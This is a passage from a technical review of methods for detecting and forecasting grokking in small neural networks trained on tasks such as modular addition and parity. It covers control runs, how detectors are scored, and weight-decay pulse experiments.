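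In networks trained on addition modulo 113, permutations and parity, the critical dimension fell gradually throughout training. Across these tasks, 20–80% of the fall on training examples and 5–50% of the fall on unseen examples came before test accuracy began to rise. The representation was therefore improving while test accuracy was flat, which agrees with the gradual circuit formation in the standard run. Because the fall is gradual, it has no distinct point that could be dated as a transition.

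The study also estimated how well the activations would guide a newly initialized readout towards the right answers, on training pairs and on unseen pairs. The difference between the two estimates was largest around the time training accuracy saturated, and it shrank towards zero as the network grokked. The peak comes near the end of memorization, which training accuracy already shows. The size of the difference is more informative, because it was much smaller in networks that generalized without a long delay. But computing it requires unseen pairs, which could also be used to measure test loss.

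*Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* measures how well training pairs with the same answer cover a point in the space of output scores. Each training point x has a weight w(x), and the potential at a point z is

ρ(z) = Σ w(x) · e^(−t · d(x, z)),

where d is distance and t sets the scale. The weights make the potential exactly 1 at every training point. To score a training point, the method first leaves that point out. The magnitude-potential ratio divides the potential from training points that share z's answer by the potential from all training points.

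Suppose that z is at distance 1 from each of two training points, and that only one of them shares its answer. With t = 1, the ratio is 0.57. If the point with the different answer moves to distance 5, the ratio rises to 0.98. A rising ratio therefore means that points with the same answer are separating from the rest.

For addition modulo 37, the average ratio on the training pairs rose before validation accuracy did, while the ratio on unseen pairs rose as validation accuracy began to climb sharply. The training ratio is more useful because it rises earlier and can be computed without unseen pairs.

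The researchers report the same pattern in a repeat of the standard run's setup, a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 113. They set the scale t to 0.01 there and to 10 for modulus 37, mainly by trial and error, so someone monitoring a new run would not know which value to trust. The measure is also slow to compute. Calculating the ratio at 51 checkpoints took about 44 minutes for each value of t, while training the transformer took under four minutes.

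### Anti-grokking

A network can also lose its ability to generalize after grokking. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained a small transformer on modular addition and a three-layer network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for much longer than usual. In both, test accuracy rose and later collapsed while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this anti-grokking. Accuracy on the images fell to about 50%, still above the 10% expected by chance, so their description of the collapse as a return to chance is too strong for that task.

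Their main detector looks for what they call correlation traps. They shuffle all the entries of a weight matrix W, which has N rows and M columns, and compute the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N. For large matrices with independent random entries of variance σ², almost all eigenvalues lie below

σ²(1 + √(M/N))².

With 512 rows, 128 columns and a variance of 1, this limit is 2.25. An eigenvalue far above the limit is a trap. Shuffling destroys any Fourier pattern in the matrix, so a trap must come from the values of the weights themselves, for example from a shared shift away from zero or a few extremely large entries.

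On the images, neither of the two layers examined had a trap before the collapse. Without weight decay, the first layer had an average of 7.5 traps after the collapse. With weight decay, it had two, and test accuracy fell only slightly. On addition, the number of traps also rose as test accuracy dropped. Counting traps can therefore detect the collapse as it happens from the weights alone, but these results don't show that it can predict the collapse in advance.

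A second detector fits an exponent, α, to the distribution of large eigenvalues in the unshuffled matrix. A smaller α means that very large eigenvalues are more common. On the images without weight decay, α averaged 4.0 before grokking, 2.9 near peak accuracy and 1.1 after the collapse. On addition, α was about 2 near peak accuracy and instead rose during the collapse, reaching 3.1 in one layer, but Prakash and Martin warn that the fit is unreliable on this task.

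Their earlier paper, *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), presents α as an early sign of the collapse in networks trained without weight decay. The later paper reports that α falls below 2 just after test accuracy drops, so α confirms the collapse rather than predicting it.

Prakash and Martin compared these signals with four others on the image task: the weight norm, the share of inactive hidden units, an entropy of the weights and the effect of deleting 10% of the weights. None of the four clearly identified the collapse. For example, the share of inactive units rose during grokking and generally kept rising afterwards, so its value alone could not distinguish a network that had yet to generalize from one that had stopped generalizing.

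They interpret the collapse on addition as forgetting. Restricted loss could test this. If it rose with test loss, the Fourier circuit itself would be deteriorating. The circuit would still be intact if restricted loss stayed low, and other parts of the output would be outweighing its contribution.

### Does cleanup continue past epoch 14,000?

Nanda and colleagues put the end of cleanup in the standard run at about epoch 14,000. Truong's one-layer transformers without normalization are the closest match to that network, and their rank settled after grokking with a lag equal to 63% of the time to grok. If the standard run grokked at epoch 10,000 and had the same relative lag, its embedding would settle at about epoch 16,300. In the networks without attention, counting the rank as settled when 20% of its fall remained, instead of 10%, shortened the lag for addition by 36%. The same reduction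 here would put settling at about epoch 14,000. The choice of tolerance alone could therefore decide whether compression outlasts cleanup in a network like this one.

Cleanup could plausibly continue with almost no effect on training or test loss if weight decay kept shrinking leftovers such as the little-used sixth frequency in the standard run's embedding. The rank would then fall, and cleanup would end later in the embedding than in the output.

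Truong also found that, for addition, networks with a higher norm grokked later (rank correlation 0.85), but the norm was only weakly correlated with when their rank settled (0.29). With five norm levels instead of nine, the second correlation had been 0.95, and Truong had at first concluded that the same process determined the timing of both events. The weaker correlation could mean that compression is a separate process. But networks with a higher norm also had a lower rank when they grokked, so they had less compression left to complete, which could weaken the correlation even if the process were the same.

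The late collapse at a weight decay of 0.5 looks less like cleanup, because the weight norm doubled during it, whereas the norm falls during cleanup in the standard run. If the embedding consisted of equal circles, a rank of 22 would correspond to 11 frequencies and a rank of 4 to two. The network may therefore have dropped frequencies that it was using, much as some of Chughtai and colleagues' networks dropped a representation after they had generalized. Deleting each frequency in turn at a checkpoint from the plateau would test this. If deleting the frequencies that later disappear hardly changed the loss, they were leftovers and the collapse was delayed cleanup. If the loss rose substantially, the network was still changing how it added long after it had grokked.

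## False alarms, control runs and forecasts

Most detector results so far come from networks that generalized, so they provide little evidence about false alarms. Researchers can measure false alarms on modular addition because small changes to the setup produce networks that never generalize or that generalize without a delay.

### Control runs

Nanda and colleagues varied the settings of the standard run and got these results:

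| Setting | Result | What a correct detector should show |
|---|---|---|
| No weight decay | Memorizes, doesn't generalize | No signal |
| 10% or 20% of the pairs | Memorizes, hasn't generalized by epoch 40,000 | No signal in that time |
| 60% or more of the pairs | Generalizes at once | An early signal, with no delay to announce |
| Modulus 401, 20% or 30% of the pairs | Generalizes at once | An early signal, with no delay to announce |
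| Modulus 401, 5% or 10% of the pairs | Memorizes, doesn't generalize | No signal |
| Modulus 53, weight decay 1 | Doesn't generalize | No signal |

A signal in a network that generalizes at once is a false alarm if the detector is meant to detect a delayed transition, but not if it is meant to find the Fourier circuit, which these networks also learn. A study has to choose between these aims before counting hits and false alarms. Wang and colleagues excluded their fastest runs, which passed 99% test accuracy by step 1,528 on average, from both counts.

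The networks with modulus 401 show why simple rules of thumb make poor detectors. They trained on 5% of their table, about 8,000 pairs, which is twice as many as in the standard run, but they only memorized. A rule based on the number of training pairs would have wrongly predicted that they would generalize.

The best control depends on the detector. With modulus 53, networks never generalized at a weight decay of 1 but grokked at 5. The networks that never generalized are a closely matched control for most detectors, but a poor one for the weight norm, since weight decay acts on the norm directly. Networks trained on 10% or 20% of the pairs are a fairer test of the norm because they have the same weight decay as the standard run.

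Control runs provide little evidence about excluded loss as a detector. It correctly did not rise in the run without weight decay, but Nanda and colleagues plotted only one seed. A network that never generalizes has no key frequencies to remove, and they don't specify which frequencies they removed in this run.

"Never generalizes" usually means "had not generalized when training stopped", and statisticians call such runs censored. Wang and colleagues report that some of their networks without weight decay generalized only after step 500,000. An alarm in a run that stopped at step 6,000 might therefore have been correct, although a warning that early would have little practical value.

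Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, distinguishes censored runs from runs in which the network has settled into the wrong structure and runs in which the experimenter has made the ability impossible to learn. For modular addition, training on a table of random answers would be an example of the last kind, because the table has no rule to find.

### Dating the event

A lead time also needs a date for generalization. Miller and colleagues fit the accuracy curve with

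A(t) = b + a · erf(s(t − t*)),

where erf is the error function, a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The constants a and b stretch and shift it so that it runs from chance accuracy to final accuracy. The fit then gives the midpoint t* and the sharpness s. The steepest slope of the curve is 2as/√π.

Suppose a network trained on addition modulo 113 has its midpoint at epoch 10,000 and a sharpness of 0.002 per epoch. Accuracy is about 50% at epoch 10,000, 90% at about epoch 10,450 and 99% at about epoch 10,820. A detector that fires at epoch 10,200 is 200 epochs after the midpoint but about 620 epochs before accuracy reaches 99%.

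Miller and colleagues fit the training curve in the same way and define the relative grokking gap as the delay between the two midpoints divided by the training midpoint. In linear models and in networks that learned parity, test accuracy rose more gradually when the gap was larger. If modular addition behaves similarly, the choice of accuracy threshold matters most in the runs that grok latest, though they did not test this.

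The fit assumes a single lasting rise in accuracy. Xu describes a run on the nested-parentheses task, at a high learning rate, that first passed 98% accuracy at step 900 but didn't stay above it until step 11,900. A detector that fired at step 5,000 would be 4,100 steps late if the transition is placed at step 900, and 6,900 steps early if it is placed at step 11,900. Xu saw no such instability in modular arithmetic.

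### Scoring a detector

Howe's scoring rules allow each detector one alarm per run, and an alarm after the event scores zero. The experimenter sets the threshold on one group of runs so that the detector raises an alarm in at most 5% of the control runs, then tests that threshold on other runs.

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher trains 20 networks that grok, typically near epoch 10,000, and 20 controls that don't. The controls train on a fifth of the input pairs and haven't generalized by epoch 40,000. The researcher compares a detector with two trivial rules.

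| Rule for the alarm | Before grokking | After grokking | Never | Median lead of early alarms | Alarms in controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector passes its threshold | 15 of 20 | 3 | 2 | 2,000 | 4 of 20 |
| Training loss levels off | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 | 8,600 | 20 of 20 |
| Epoch 6,000 arrives | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 | 4,000 | 20 of 20 |

The detector has a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. The trivial rules give earlier warnings and miss no transitions, but they don't distinguish runs that grok from controls. If the detector had also fired in 15 of the 20 controls (75%), it would have been no better than those rules at predicting whether a run will grok.

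Now suppose that the researcher trains the controls for longer and five of them grok, including three in which the detector had fired. Although the detector has not changed, the false-alarm rate falls from 4 in 20 to 1 in 15, or 7%, and the hit rate becomes 18 in 25, or 72%.

The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common grokking is. At the original rates, if 100 of 1,000 runs grokked, the detector would give 75 correct alarms and 180 false ones, so 29% of its alarms would be correct. In the test with equal groups, 79% of the alarms that came before grokking or in controls were correct.

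A forecast of the grokking date also has to beat a fixed date, which Sivasankar's synchronization score failed to do on most tasks. A fixed date predicts well when all runs share the same settings but fails when the settings differ. Nanda and colleagues report faster grokking with stronger weight decay, although the average times they list, 3,000 epochs at 0.3 and 20,000 at 3.0, show the opposite and look swapped.

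Checkpoint spacing limits the precision of any lead. With a checkpoint every 500 epochs, an alarm recorded at epoch 8,000 could reflect a change just after epoch 7,500, and an event recorded at epoch 8,500 could have happened just after epoch 8,000, so the true lead could be anywhere from 0 to 1,000 epochs, not exactly the recorded 500. A detector that needs a whole window of training adds its own delay, because an observer can't compute its output until the window ends.

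A few control runs give little information about a detector's false-alarm rate. If a detector stays silent in all of n controls, the 95% upper confidence limit on that rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The limit is 95% for one control and 45% for five, the minimum Howe requires in each group. At least 59 silent controls are needed to bring the limit below 5%.

### Forecasts from loss and output probabilities

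Nanda and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had no general way to predict when the transition would happen. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, published the same year, Notsawo and colleagues tried to answer the easier question of whether a network will generalize at all. They trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. For each combination, they removed the slow trend from the first 400 steps of the training loss and measured the energy of the remaining oscillations.

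Notsawo and colleagues then placed a map of this energy beside a map of validation accuracy after 10,000 steps, and the two looked similar. A reliable forecast of this kind would save 96% of the training in runs that were going to fail. But the evidence is only visual, with no threshold, hit rate or false-alarm rate, and they count immediate generalization as grokking. They also note that high learning rates increase oscillations without leading to grokking, which would probably cause false alarms.

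They fitted the curve a · r^(−γ) + b to the generalization step as a function of the training share r, and stopped any run that hadn't generalized 1,000 steps after the predicted step. This rule is useful because it keeps the waiting time consistent across training shares and turns every unusually slow seed into a control.

Wang and colleagues measure false alarms directly. Every two steps, they record the log-probability of the right answer on 100 training pairs and summarize them by 19 percentiles. For each window of 500 steps, they fit a linear rule that predicts the next percentiles from recent ones. They run this rule forward from the start of the window and compare the predicted percentiles with the actual ones. The residual is the size of the error relative to the size of the data.

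The main rule raises an alarm when the residual exceeds ten times the run's own baseline in two consecutive windows. It fired before generalization in four of the five runs that grokked, and it also fired in six of the 12 controls. The 95% intervals are 28–99% for the hit rate and 21–79% for the false-alarm rate. The four early alarms came a median of 1,068 steps before generalization. In the fifth run, the alarm came after generalization, and including it lowers the median lead to 574 steps.

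The rule then failed on a second group of seeds. It fired in none of the 16 runs, so it gave no false alarms but missed all five transitions. The same threshold had caught 80% of the transitions in the first group, and only the random seeds were meant to differ between the two.

Wang and colleagues also report that, without the fixed threshold, the residual ranked a randomly chosen grokking run above a randomly chosen control 93% of the time, with an interval of 75–100%. The result depends on how runs are scored. When they scored a related set of 22 runs by each run's highest residual, the figure fell to 41%, worse than guessing. The residual often climbed highest in networks without weight decay, which hadn't generalized when training stopped.

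On those 22 runs, the weight norm separated grokking runs from controls almost perfectly, at 98%. The controls seem to differ from the grokking runs mainly in having less weight decay, so the norm may reflect little more than that setting. It did not help predict when transitions would happen. In a comparison that set each threshold to allow false alarms in half the controls of another group, the residual detected three of four transitions, with a median lead of about 270 steps, while the norm raised no alarms.

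The residual does seem to mark a sensitive period. When Wang and colleagues disturbed the weights by 1%, accuracy over the next 1,000 steps deviated about three times as much if the residual was high. They also tried halving the learning rate when the alarm fired, but this gave no reliable speed-up and prevented grokking in one of ten runs.

### A forecaster with intervals

Howe applied stricter rules to 466 grokking runs, on modular arithmetic and on images of handwritten digits. On the images, a forecaster that combined several measures gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay, and raised no false alarms in networks that had learned the wrong structure. It stopped working when Howe changed the training method. The changes disrupted the measures that had kept false alarms low, including the weight norm.

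On modular arithmetic, no forecaster kept false alarms within the 5% limit. Some control networks had formed the expected internal structure but still couldn't generalize, and they showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before grokking. Choosing a different threshold therefore wouldn't solve the problem, because a measure can correctly detect part of the circuit in a network that will never generalize.

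Another of Howe's candidates, a spectral indicator that needed no labels, gave a lead of 34,200 steps in validation. Howe then tested it on new runs with the rule fixed in advance, and it gave false alarms in controls with the wrong structure. Within individual runs, it had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to the training method. Those changes also shifted when grokking occurred, which had made the indicator look predictive.

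The forecasts with calibrated intervals come from a different task. Howe trained 30 two-layer language models that differed only in their seed and forecast when each would develop induction heads. These attention heads continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed it before. A simpler head, which attends to the previous word, forms first. The models formed this simpler head in almost the same order as they developed induction heads (rank correlation 0.977), with a median lead of 975 steps.

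A threshold on training loss gave the same correlation but a lead of only 50 steps. It ranked the runs well because it fired as the change was happening. Howe therefore reports correlation and lead together.

Howe measured the forecast errors on 15 models and chose an interval width that should cover 90% of new cases. The intervals were 300 steps wide and contained the true date for all 15 remaining models. The 30 dates spanned 1,750 steps, so the intervals were much more informative than a fixed date. With the rule unchanged, the intervals also contained the true date for all 10 models with a new configuration and 9 of 10 models trained on a new artificial language.

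Only deliberate tests revealed the rule's limits. Howe built a language in which attending to the previous word was useful in itself, and the alarm then fired in all ten models that couldn't learn induction. Also requiring some early copying behavior removed these false alarms. Halving the learning rate made the lead 2.3 times as long, so Howe replaced the fixed lead of 975 steps with a forecast that induction would occur at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm fired. This forecast covered all five models at a new learning rate.

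Howe calls the false-alarm rate certified because the corrected rule raised no false alarms in 33 control runs. By the formula above, the true rate could still be almost 9%. Even so, the evidence is far better than for any detector on modular addition, where nobody has found an early sign that passes the same test.

### Weight-decay pulses

The detectors above measure a network's current state. Lin and Wang, in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, instead measured how a network's future responds to a small disturbance:

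1. Train a network until it groks, saving its complete state every 25 epochs. This includes the optimizer's memory and the state of the random number generator.
2. Return to one saved state and change the weight decay for 500 epochs.
3. Restore the original weight decay and continue training.
4. Record how much earlier or later this branch reaches a given test accuracy than the original run did.
5. Repeat with ten sizes of change, from −0.25 to +0.25, at every saved state from full training accuracy until 1,000 epochs before the network reached 95% test accuracy.

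They did this for 70 runs on three tasks, which required 239,260 branches. In the main task, the network receives two numbers from 0 to 47 and decides whether they have the same parity. One run fitted its training data at epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy at epoch 9,625.

In that run, pulses that raised or lowered weight decay before about epoch 5,000 changed when the network generalized, but in no consistent order. From around epoch 5,000–5,500, higher weight decay during a pulse consistently led to earlier generalization. Test accuracy was still at chance at that point, and the network didn't reach 90% for about another 4,000 epochs.

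To follow this change over 30 runs, Lin and Wang fitted a straight line to the five responses in each direction. Random responses to five doses give an average R² of ¼, so they used

corrected R² = (R² − ¼) / ¾,

which is 0 on average for random responses and 1 for a perfect line. The average rose during the plateau and approached 1 near its end.

In the same runs, by contrast, the average weight norm stayed within about 4% of its value when the network first fitted its training data, and its small changes were unrelated to the changes in corrected R² (median rank correlation −0.03). The norm began its sustained fall only when test loss started to improve.

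Restricted loss here keeps only the checkerboard pattern of the correct outputs and the average of the network's output. It gave hardly more warning, with a lead of about 50 epochs. In the four runs that Lin and Wang checked, excluded loss kept falling during the plateau and rose only near generalization. The long lead of both losses in the standard run is therefore not a general property of grokking.

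Lin and Wang also tested whether a pulse changes which solution the network reaches. They took the original network and the branch when each first reached 95% test accuracy, and looked for a barrier of high test loss along the straight line between them in weight space. Early pulses in the parity task often led to solutions separated from the original by such a barrier. For late pulses the barrier was close to zero, so these pulses changed when the network generalized, with little effect on the solution it reached.

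Some of the early disorder could be due to elapsed time, since a branch that splits off earlier has longer to drift. To check this, Lin and Wang compared pulses that started 500 epochs apart in three parity runs and followed the branches for several thousand epochs. The earlier pulses sent training in visibly different directions, while the later ones left it on nearly the same path. This suggests that elapsed time isn't the main explanation, although the evidence comes from only three runs.

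The parity runs are also unusual. Of 1,000 networks, 177 reached 95% test accuracy and 105 had a long plateau followed by a single sharp rise. Lin and Wang used the first 30 of these.

The modular addition experiment used 16 seeds without any selection. The network has no attention and learns addition modulo 67 from 570 of the 2,278 distinct pairs, counting a + b and b + a as one. It was trained with a weight decay of 2, so the pulses changed the weight decay by 2.5–12.5%. Over 68,320 branches, the effects on timing again became ordered before visible generalization, and this was highly consistent across seeds. The barriers were already low well before the order appeared, so the two changes don't coincide in this task.

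On addition, Lin and Wang did not compare the pulses with restricted loss, and the norm does fall before generalization. The evidence that the pulses reveal something other detectors miss therefore comes from parity. The addition experiment shows that the network's response to weight decay changes during the plateau, but not whether it changes near the start, in the middle or at the end of circuit formation.

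The pulses can't serve as a warning either. Each response is a shift in the date of generalization, so an observer can't compute it until the network generalizes, and it doesn't exist in a control that never generalizes. The pulses are useful for providing another date against which to test detectors that need less compute.

### Checkpoints for a common test

Differences in seeds, architectures and event definitions make it hard to compare detectors across studies. Published checkpoints would remove much of this difficulty. 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition* provides a second set of checkpoints, in addition to those from the standard run. Its main run closely follows the standard setup and has 400 checkpoints, one every 100 epochs. Training accuracy passed 99% at epoch 136 and test accuracy passed 90% at epoch 10,017.

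This set already includes dates for parts of the circuit. For each of the network's four main frequencies, 575-lab took the plane in which the embedding shows that frequency most strongly and measured what share of the signal there really has that frequency. The share passed 90% at these epochs:

| Frequency | Epoch | Compared with 90% test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 4,100 | leads by about 5,900 |
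| 21 | 8,400 | leads by about 1,600 |
| 44 | 9,600 | leads by about 400 |
| 26 | 10,300 | lags by about 300 |

In this run, a detector that responds to the first clean circle would give a long warning, while one that requires all four would give no warning. Two further frequencies grew for a while and then nearly disappeared. The embedding's frequencies hardly changed from epoch 15,000 onward. That epoch is close to the range estimated earlier for when the embedding's rank would settle in the standard run.

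An observer could compute restricted and excluded loss, the weight norm, curvature, the commutator defect, the LLC, effective rank and the loops from the same 400 checkpoints. These checkpoints are too far apart for the residual of Wang and colleagues, which needs measurements every two steps. Retraining the network to get those measurements might not reproduce the run. An earlier run with the same seed, settings and data ended with five frequencies instead of four, which 575-lab attributes to tiny rounding differences on the graphics processor.

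One run can show the order in which detectors change, but not how often they give false alarms. The collection also has a run modulo 53, with 200 checkpoints, but that network generalized too, at epoch 1,637. It was trained on half the pairs. Nanda and colleagues trained networks with the same modulus and weight decay on 30% of the pairs, and those never generalized, so repeating the run with less data might provide a matching control. Training the modulus-113 network took about 21 minutes on one graphics processor. At that speed, the 59 controls needed to show a false-alarm rate below 5% would take about 21 hours.
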